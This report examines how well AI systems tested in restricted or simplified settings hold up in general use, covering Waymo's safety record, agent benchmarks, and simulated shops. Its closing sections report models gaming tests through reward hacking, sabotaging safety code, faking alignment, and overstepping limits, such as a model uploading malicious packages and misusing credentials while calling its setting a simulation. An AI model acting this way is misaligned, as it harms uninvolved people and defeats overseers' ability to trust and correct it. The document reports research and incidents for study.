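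*Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) cites other critics, who object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers and think the results mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. That explanation does not fit the pattern of crashes very well, because emergency braking mainly stops a car from hitting the one in front, while Waymo's largest gain is at intersections. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The age of the cars therefore makes little difference. The figures show that Waymo is safer than the people now on the road, but because these include distracted and drunk drivers, they do not show that it is safer than a sober,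 attentive driver.

Easy streets alone cannot explain this safety, because the human drivers in the benchmark used similar streets in the same places. But driving conditions may still differ, because Waymo can suspend service in a storm while other people keep driving, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. A better estimate of how much the restrictions contribute would require a second fleet with the same software and no restrictions, which would be irresponsible to put on the road.

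### What went wrong as the service grew?

Crash rates omit many kinds of bad driving, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine without hitting anything. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that safety dashboards can understate unusual cases and traffic jams, as Infobae reports. Several such problems appeared as Waymo expanded.

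Drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations, according to The Straits Times article *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and issued a formal recall in December. Most of the incidents known to regulators happened after the update, so in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

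This fault more likely went unnoticed because the early service was small and somebody had to record the violations. The restricted area probably did not hide it, because Waymo's earlier cities have school buses too. Human error was also a cause. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly behind a bus and drove on only after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that there were no children.

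In December 2025 a fire cut off electricity to much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights. One emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, and workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to check, and that the outage had caused a surge in these requests. It then gave the cars information about power cuts so that they would proceed with less delay.

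The city's usual reliability had hidden the problem. One broken traffic light leads to one request, which a remote worker can answer in seconds, but hundreds of broken lights cause many cars to send requests at once. These failures cluster like those described earlier for software agents, so testing each intersection separately would not have found the problem.

In April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo recalled its software and, while it worked on a better remedy, made the operating environment easier again by pausing service in parts of Texas and Georgia and removing roads with a high risk of flooding from its service areas. Dry weather in the company's first city may have kept the fault rare.

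Within six months of the start of public freeway service, Waymo cars began driving into closed construction zones, at least 13 times in five weeks. The restriction to ordinary streets had hidden this fault almost completely. The company told regulators that its software either had not recognised the zones or had prioritised avoiding other hazards, according to Self Driving Cars 360. Maps made in advance are also out of date wherever a road is temporarily closed.

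Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It resumed the rides in Phoenix on 29 July, as Engadget reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. In early November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The California DMV then banned Waymo from the state's freeways. One reason for the ban, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, was that the incidents had continued after Waymo's corrections. Waymo also halted freeway service in other states.

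*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two more recalls on 19 November, which together cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November. Officers direct traffic on ordinary streets too, so the situation was uncommon in the restricted area but not excluded from it.

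Investigators are also still examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. She had just climbed out of a car in a line of traffic. Children stepping out from between cars are a familiar danger on any city street, so restricting the cars to certain areas probably did not hide this risk.

These incidents make the record more mixed than the crash rates suggest, but they also show an advantage of expanding in stages. Waymo could withdraw from freeways and keep operating elsewhere, and it reported no collisions or injuries in the closed freeway lanes. The stages are less reassuring as a method of testing, because Waymo found a fault on freeways, corrected it, and met the same fault when it returned. The crash comparison also excludes freeways, so its 82% figure doesn't cover the part of the service that the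 state considered an imminent danger.

The evidence on whether driving skills carry over to new places is mixed. Waymo's injury crash rates stayed low when it moved into new cities with similar streets, including Atlanta, where they were 87% below the human benchmark. But moving to a different kind of road exposed a serious weakness within months.

### Cruise and Tesla

Waymo is the most successful driverless taxi company, so its record gives a favorable picture of what restricted areas can achieve. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in a restricted part of San Francisco, but the restriction alone was not enough to ensure safety or keep the service running. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and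 General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

Tesla aimed from the start for a system that could drive on almost any road. It sold customers a version that a human driver had to supervise, and expected to make the supervision unnecessary by improving the software. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road within about a year. Tesla did not open a robotaxi service until June 2025, when it also restricted driverless operation to a limited area, part of Austin, and kept an employee in the passenger seat.

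Tesla's driverless record is still hard to judge. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). An investigation opened so early provides little evidence about how safe the car is. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's competitors, because only Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a human.

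Tesla publishes crash figures for its supervised system, but these count only crashes that remain after human drivers have corrected the software's mistakes. They also include many freeway miles, while Waymo's comparison includes none. Even perfect data would not isolate the effect of the restricted area, because Waymo's cars have laser and radar sensors and Tesla's rely mainly on cameras.

The two approaches have produced different kinds of capability. Tesla's supervised system works on far more roads, while Waymo's cars drive without a human driver on far fewer. Someone who wants to sleep on the way home in Phoenix will prefer Waymo, but it is no use to someone in a town it hasn't mapped.

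### Should roads and pedestrians change too?

In a 2016 article for *Wired*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and his colleague Yuanqing Lin proposed going further than restricting the cars to suitable streets. They argued that safe driverless cars would need modest changes to infrastructure, a design that made them easy to recognise and predict, and a public that understood how they behaved.

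The argument became heated two years later, when a reporter from *The Verge* asked Ng about unusual situations such as a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many cars could cope with one at a crossing. But he would rather work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate than build AI to handle a pogo stick in the middle of a highway. By then he was on the board of Drive.ai, which was about to start a driverless service in a small part of Frisco, Texas.

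The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied on his blog that the great promise of driverless cars had been to eliminate traffic deaths, and that Ng now seemed to make this conditional on retraining everybody else. Brooks had earlier described how pedestrians and drivers near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, use glances and small movements to settle who goes first, often away from marked crossings. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, told Bloomberg that Ng was redefining the goal to make the job easier. Marcus added that if driverless cars were safe only when completely separated from people, trains already provided that technology.

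Ng had asked for much less than separation, so the comparison with trains is a little unfair. Brooks's objection is stronger, because a safety claim means little if it assumes that pedestrians behave well. Later evidence mostly supports him on this point. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have, in cities where people cross the road much as they always did, so retraining pedestrians does not seem to have been necessary.

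The case for modest changes to infrastructure looks better than it did in 2018. Waymo's cars have had trouble with closed lanes, unlit traffic lights and officers' gestures, all of which involve people or equipment meant to direct traffic. A construction crew that already puts out cones could also send the closure's location to nearby cars, and pedestrians wouldn't have to do anything differently. This would cost money and would fail whenever a crew forgot, so the cars would still need to recognise cones. Whether the public should pay for such changes is part of the question of how far people should adapt the world to machines.

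### From cars to general-purpose AI

Waymo's record is fairly strong evidence that an AI system can do a difficult job more safely than people do when its developers control where it works and widen the area gradually. Several features of driving make that control possible, and general-purpose AI lacks most of them.

A driverless car's software can compare the car's position with a map to detect whether it has reached the edge of its permitted area. A request to a language model has no position to check against a map. If a company decides that its assistant should not give medical advice, somebody still has to decide whether that rules out a question about how much coffee is safe during pregnancy, and users can phrase the same question in many ways.

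A car that is unsure can also usually slow down or pull over. This is a reasonable default, although the San Francisco power cut showed that stopping can sometimes do harm. An AI agent that stops halfway through a payroll run may leave half the staff unpaid, and it may be unclear whether stopping or continuing does less harm.

Driving also has an unusually good measure of failure. Researchers can use police records, insurance claims and mileage to estimate how often people crash on the streets where driverless cars operate, though they still disagree about how to adjust the figures. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often human advisers, programmers or office workers cause harm per thousand tasks. Without them, a developer would find it much harder to show that an AI system was ready for the next stage.

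The commercial incentives also differ between driverless taxis and general-purpose assistants. A taxi that works in only one city is a useful product, so Waymo could earn money while operating within its limits. People value a general-purpose assistant largely because they can ask it about anything, so restricting it to a few approved subjects would remove much of what they pay for.

The comparison works better for agents with a narrow job. A shop could let its refund agent handle small refunds for one kind of product, then larger sums, then other products, and go back a stage if complaints rose. Waymo's experience on freeways suggests the shop should test the agent afresh on each new kind of refund, however well it had handled the old ones.

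## Which failures appear only in general use?

Waymo's cars drove safely on ordinary streets for years before a serious weakness appeared in freeway construction zones. Long before driverless cars, people worried that success in a simplified setting was weak evidence of success elsewhere. AI researchers and their critics first argued about this in the context of programs that worked with toy blocks.

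### Microworlds

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote SHRDLU, a program that moved blocks and pyramids around a simulated table in response to typed English. If a user asked for a block that had another on top of it, the program moved the top one first and could later explain why. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, called such settings "micro-worlds". They admitted that almost any statement about a micro-world would be false if made about the real world, but thought a large collection of micro-worlds would be worth building.

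The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the late 1970s that this could not lead to everyday intelligence, because a microworld is not a small piece of the real one. The "world" of business, for example, makes sense only to someone who already knows a good deal about what people want and how they treat each other. Dreyfus borrowed another example from Herbert Simon. SHRDLU could identify which blocks it owned, but only by checking whether they had the label "owned", and adding more blocks to the table would not have given it a better grasp of ownership. Simon suggested that a program that understood ownership might look for a receipt, or respond differently to a request to move somebody else's box.

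Rodney Brooks argued in the 1980s that when engineers build a robot for a simplified world, one part of it can easily come to depend on some simplification without their noticing. Other parts then depend on that part, and the engineers may have to rebuild everything when the robot moves to an ordinary room. Brooks therefore wanted researchers to build complete robots for the real world from the start, even if those robots could do only simple things. One robot from his laboratory wandered around the offices collecting empty drink cans. A company he co-founded later sold robot vacuum cleaners for ordinary homes, though even these relied on flat floors and on owners picking up loose cables.

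Later events support part of each argument. Winograd came to agree with much of Dreyfus's criticism, and nobody reached general-purpose AI by joining microworlds together. Language models learned about receipts and theft from text that people had written for other purposes. But Dreyfus also doubted that any collection of facts could supply the background that people share, and that doubt is harder to defend now that models trained largely on text can discuss ownership quite sensibly. Brooks's warning about hidden dependence has held up better, because it applies to any system that learns or is tested in one setting and works in another.

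### What 3,000 successful tests leave out

Suppose a shop tests its refund agent on 3,000 requests and the agent handles all of them correctly. If the agent's true failure rate were 0.1%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing every test (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for requests like those in the test.

Now suppose that 1% of real requests are of a kind that the tests left out, such as returns of gifts that somebody else paid for, and that the agent gets half of these wrong. If u is the share of untested situations, f the failure rate in tested situations and g the failure rate in untested ones, the overall failure rate is

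(1 − u)f + ug.

Even if f is zero, this comes to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%, or five times the limit the tests seemed to establish. A shop with 1,000 refund requests a day would expect at least five mistakes a day instead of at most one. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because they only improve the estimate of f.

Choosing the test requests at random from real ones would work much better. About 30 of the 3,000 would involve gifts, and the agent would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing every test. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, lists what published benchmarks typically miss: distribution shift, live permissions, changing interfaces and incidents that develop over a long period. A random sample of last year's requests would also miss most of these.

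Random sampling also fails for very rare situations. If a kind of request turns up once in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including one, but a service that handles a million requests will get about ten. This may partly explain why Waymo's problems with floods and a citywide power cut appeared only as its fleet grew. The 1% share of unfamiliar situations can also change, and will rise if customers discover wording that gets them refunds they are not owed.

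### Learning the wrong rule

In these examples the agent meets a situation it never learned to handle. A system can also learn the wrong rule in a simple training environment, because several rules may earn the same reward there.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on many levels that all had the coin at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over the pits and avoided the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the end had always earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured the rule the designers intended.

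The agent's skill carried over to the new levels. It did very well on unseen levels of the original kind, so if its developers had tested it only on those, they would have had no reason for concern. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues put the coin in a random place in a few percent of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often.

Language models can pick up similar shortcuts. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that models associate certain grammatical patterns with certain subjects because the two often occur together in training text. A model that correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but no meaning. Users are unlikely to ask nonsense questions, but they may ask sensible ones in an unusual form, and the model may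 do worse because the familiar pattern is missing. Stronger models may no longer make this particular mistake.

Researchers can vary the training environment at random so that the wrong rules stop working, a method roboticists call domain randomisation. If simulated scenes vary enough, a system can handle a real scene as another variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a system to locate objects using only simulated images with random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. The images looked nothing like photographs, but the system could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

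In 2019, OpenAI used the same idea to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The simulation varied the cube's size, the friction and many other properties, over ranges that widened as the system improved. The real hand could cope with some disturbances that were absent from the simulation, such as a rubber glove over its fingers, but it solved the most thoroughly scrambled cubes only about 20% of the time.

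Randomisation makes an environment less easy by adding more kinds of situation, but it keeps other features that make it easy, such as clear feedback and harmless mistakes. The deliberate errors and omissions in *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s simulator followed the same approach. The weakness of randomisation is that engineers can vary only what they have thought to represent. They can vary friction by changing a number in the simulator, but specifying the range of wishes and misunderstandings a shop's customers might have is much harder. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have established ways to check that a training environment works correctly but have done far less to measure how varied or realistic it is.

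### Tidy and untidy work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has studied how agents handle messy tasks. It estimates an agent's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In 2025 its researchers also scored their longer tasks for "messiness", giving each task one point for each of 16 signs it showed, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate with others in real time.

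Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point on the messiness score lowered the average success rate by roughly 8%. But success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points over roughly two years in both the messier and the tidier groups, so messiness did not noticeably slow improvement.

The tasks in the test were only mildly messy. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR also acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and standards that a program can't check.

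Automatic tests can miss problems in code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent that attempted real programming jobs and passed the automatic tests on 38% of them. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to use. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. It asked four open-source software maintainers to review 296 code changes by five AI models, along with some written by people, without telling them which were which. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of the human changes that their own projects had adopted. Even after METR allowed for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke something else, while others were just badly written.

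METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after hearing the reviewer's comments. METR also thinks better instructions would have solved many of the problems. The score rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly with human reviewers than with automatic tests, but that difference largely disappeared when METR counted only the best model at each date.

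METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks and some that require judgment, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In one task, models had to design a new test of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Yet METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

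AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.

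In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that figures like these discredit the usual forecasts. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. METR's times also come from people new to a project, who by some estimates take up to ten times as long as an expert. If the full factor of ten applied, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times as long as Naam's. His general point is probably still right, but much of the gap may come from measuring human time in two different ways.

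The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a better guide to how fast the gap is closing. It gives agents complete projects that clients had paid human freelancers to do, in fields such as animation, architecture and game design, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Common problems included damaged files, missing parts and amateurish work, although agents of that period already scored well on many tidier tests. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both the company's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

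The best score therefore rose by nearly 39 percentage points in about a year, on projects that clients had originally commissioned from people. This suggests that many failures that appeared only outside tidy benchmarks were due to the limits of the models of the time and were not permanent. But Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. The index is also simpler than real freelance work because the instructions and files are fixed in advance, so the agent never has to deal with a client who changes their mind.

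### A simulated shop and a real one

Shopkeeping allows an unusually close comparison between a simulation and real customers. In early 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. The agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day in fees. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended with an average of about $1,570 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it.

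Soon afterwards, in Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had the same model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Staff talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also told some customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

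The simulated customers only varied how much they bought according to price and other conditions. They could not ask for a discount, so success in the simulation was no evidence that the agent could refuse one. The invented account is a different kind of failure because a model can make things up in any setting. A simulation in which customers needed payment details might have revealed it. Vending-Bench did reveal some failures, including a run in which an agent wrongly believed that a delivery had arrived, decided that the business had closed, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

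Project Vend was a single trial whose customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the agent, so other shops might have had less trouble. The shop did much better later in 2025, after Anthropic gave it newer models, software for tracking customers and costs, and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. The remedy therefore included an easier environment, but its effect can't be separated from that of the newer models. The improvements did not stop *Wall Street Journal* reporters from persuading the agent running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away most of its stock.

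Andon Labs then released a second, harder version of Vending-Bench in November 2025, which includes suppliers who try to overcharge, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Most simulations probably improve this way. A failure appears in real use, and developers add it to the simulation so that the next system encounters it earlier.

### Faulty tools and unclear requests

Developers can introduce faults on purpose, so they don't have to wait for every failure to happen naturally. Several research teams did this in 2026, and their results also provide some of the missing evidence on Ding and Wang's claim that agents need reliable responses.

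*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) randomly rejected a share of an agent's tool requests, as an overloaded service might. Rejecting 10% noticeably reduced success on both short and long tasks, and rejecting 30% reduced it further. Ding and Wang's formula predicts such a drop, but retries can recover most of the loss, so the size of the drop depends on how the agent responds to rejections as well as how often they occur.

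This test covers only the easier half of the problem, because a rejected request produces an error message. Ding and Wang also worried about wrong answers that look right. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced one fault at a chosen point in each task and compared the outcome with the same model's outcome without the fault. The type of fault mattered less than whether the agent could see it.

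Agents don't always respond sensibly to visible errors either. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents sometimes made up a result even after receiving a clear error message. When a tool silently returned only part of its output, they got no error message. Asking agents to reflect on their work did not make them recover reliably. The paper cites another benchmark in which agents designed to reflect on their mistakes handled combined faults worse than simpler agents did.

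Agents also seem too ready to trust the information they are given. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered users' messages, written procedures, notes from earlier steps and descriptions of tools. The agents rarely questioned the changes and often passed on the wrong information without checking it. If a shop's returns policy were changed from "30 days" to "300 days", a refund agent with this weakness might simply apply the new limit. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that a wide range of models did worse when another benchmark, AgentNoiseBench, added noise to both users' requests and tools' replies.

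This excessive trust may be another rule learned from easy environments. If the tools in training always work, using whatever a tool returns earns as much reward as checking whether the result makes sense, and it takes fewer steps. None of these studies shows that training caused the habit, but if it did, an obvious remedy is to add faults to the training environments. *Learning to Act under Noise* proposes this and criticizes earlier research for mostly measuring the problem without trying to fix it.

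Too many faults can prevent the agent from learning at all. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained a small model with tools that failed at random. When 10% of tool calls failed, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, because it completed fewer tasks and so earned fewer useful rewards. In a task with 20 tool calls, a 10% fault rate would disrupt 88% of attempts, while a 2% rate would disrupt 33%. A low rate, or one that rises as the agent improves, therefore seems more promising, and larger models may tolerate more faults.

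The model in that experiment always received an error message when a tool failed. To teach an agent to notice a plausible but wrong price, developers need a simulator that sometimes returns one and a checker with access to the right price. They also have to include enough odd-looking but correct prices, or the agent may learn to reject every bargain.

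## Can simplified settings hide unsafe behaviour?

An agent that trusts a wrong price makes a factual mistake. An agent can also misbehave by cheating, exceeding its permissions or damaging someone else's property when it could have done the task properly or left it undone. Simplified settings could allow such misconduct in three ways. A flawed training environment might teach it. Good conduct learned in conversation might not carry over to work with tools. And a model that recognises an artificial test might behave better there than in real use.

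### When training rewards cheating

A model that learns to reward hack, for example by making the tests pass without fixing the bug, will write bad code. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. As a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to misbehave in situations outside its training.

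Researchers started with a model trained only to predict text. They told it about several ways to cheat, using extra documents or hints in its instructions, then trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's development that they knew could be cheated. One trick was to end a program early with the code that normally means success, so the checker recorded a pass even though no test had run.

Throughout training, the researchers also measured the model's behaviour in other situations, and it worsened on every measure at about the time the model learned to cheat. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety-research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned privately before half of its replies about how to seem better behaved than it was. It also cooperated with malicious actors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to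 Maximise Reward'*.

Three countermeasures worked: preventing the cheating itself, making the model's safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which the model's instructions during training state that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model cheated as much as ever but showed 75% to 90% less misconduct elsewhere. Since it cheated in the same ways for the same rewards, the cheating alone can't explain why misconduct spreads. A likely explanation is that human text links cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, so that rewarding a model for what it treats as cheating strengthens the other kinds too, and that telling the model the cheating is acceptable weakens this link.

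This experiment shows that a flawed environment can have this effect, but not how often it does, because the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The runs that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. The researchers then put the models in unrelated situations, including one where an AI trading assistant could gain influence by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a human colleague. The models that had learned to cheat scored worse across these situations than models trained on a repaired version of the same environment. Inoculation prompting brought the scores back to roughly the level of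 models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then praised reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models without this preparation, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated opinion of cheating therefore does not reliably predict how cheating will affect it. Inoculation prompting is not fully dependable either, since another group that repeated the Anthropic experiment found no measurable benefit from it.

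Repairing the environment avoids these uncertainties, but it takes a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its training environments before training began and still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the run. Some of the public environments it used gave away the answers. One left the official bug fix in the project's version history, where the model could look it up. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a separate agent to search for such weaknesses, repaired those it found, and repeated the search until the agent found no more. This procedure is sensible, but it only shows that this particular agent could find no more weaknesses. A model that becomes more capable during training may find one that the agent missed.

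### Do harmless mistakes make agents reckless?

Even in environments without these flaws, an agent whose mistakes do no real damage during training may become careless and stay careless once deployed. This would count against the general claim, because limiting the damage from mistakes seems the most clearly safe way to make an environment easier.

Several incidents in 2026 gave the objection some support. In September Anthropic analysed four cases in which its models had attacked real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a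 security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real.

Anthropic suggests that models may be inclined to conclude they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. It found episodes in Mythos 5's training that fit this suggestion. In one, the model had no payment card, so it bought a ticket with a colleague's, reasoning that this was only a sandbox. In others, it guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other people's passwords. About 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes contained reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused in this way. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible.

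But the rest of the evidence doesn't show that training caused the recklessness. In the affected group of tasks, such acts fell from 0.65% of episodes to 0.14% over Mythos 5's training. Claude Opus 5 ended its training with a slightly higher rate, 0.21%, yet behaved much better when Anthropic later simulated the incident. Mythos 5 also rarely used the same excuse in training. Of the episodes in which it argued its way around a rule, it reasoned that the situation was not real in only 0.5%, and that the tests would not check in 42%.

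The popularity of "the tests won't check" suggests a better way to state the objection. What a mistake costs in reward is separate from the harm it does. Suppose a risky shortcut raises an agent's chance of finishing a task by a, and breaks something with probability q. The checker awards one point for a finished task and deducts c points for a breakage. On average, training favours the shortcut if

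a > qc.

If a shortcut raises the success rate by five percentage points and breaks something one time in ten, any penalty above half the reward for success will discourage it. If the checker ignores breakages, the penalty c is zero, and every shortcut that raises the success rate will increase the agent's expected reward. Breaking a simulated database can reduce the agent's reward as much as breaking a real one, if the checker inspects it.

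On this account, training an agent where its mistakes do no harm need not make it reckless, but leaving those mistakes unpenalised might. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. One way would be to train two copies of a model on the same simulated tasks, penalise breakages for only one, and then compare how they behave where breakages cause real harm.

Anthropic came closest when it compared two versions of Mythos 5 that shared the first half of their reinforcement learning. One then received more "alignment environments", which teach a model where to stop. For example, Anthropic might add a legitimate obstacle to an ordinary task and reward the model only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. Anthropic then scored both versions from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) for biased reasoning, the tendency to explain away evidence against an action. The median score was 6 when the versions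 split. It fell to 2 in the version with the extra environments and to 4 in the other version, which Anthropic released.

So training in artificial tasks can evidently teach restraint. The comparison may be imperfect, because Anthropic had also penalised the released version for asking unnecessary questions, and the scores come from simulated tests.

Anthropic suspects that some models overstepped boundaries more because of reward hacking than because of harmless practice. It built a simplified simulation of another company's incident, in which an AI system attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

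### From chat to tools

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that after ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, their cheating model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that models that refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when they controlled a web browser.

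The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the same kind of gap after an incident in one of its hacking tests. During the test, in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation with simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed. They started from the model's summary of its earlier work and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and outside the exercise.

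With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still carried on with the attack in every run the researchers observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it carried on in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. The comparison also changes more than one thing, because the model answers a question in a single reply but works on the task over many steps. Järviniemi and colleagues think safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to the details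 of that training.

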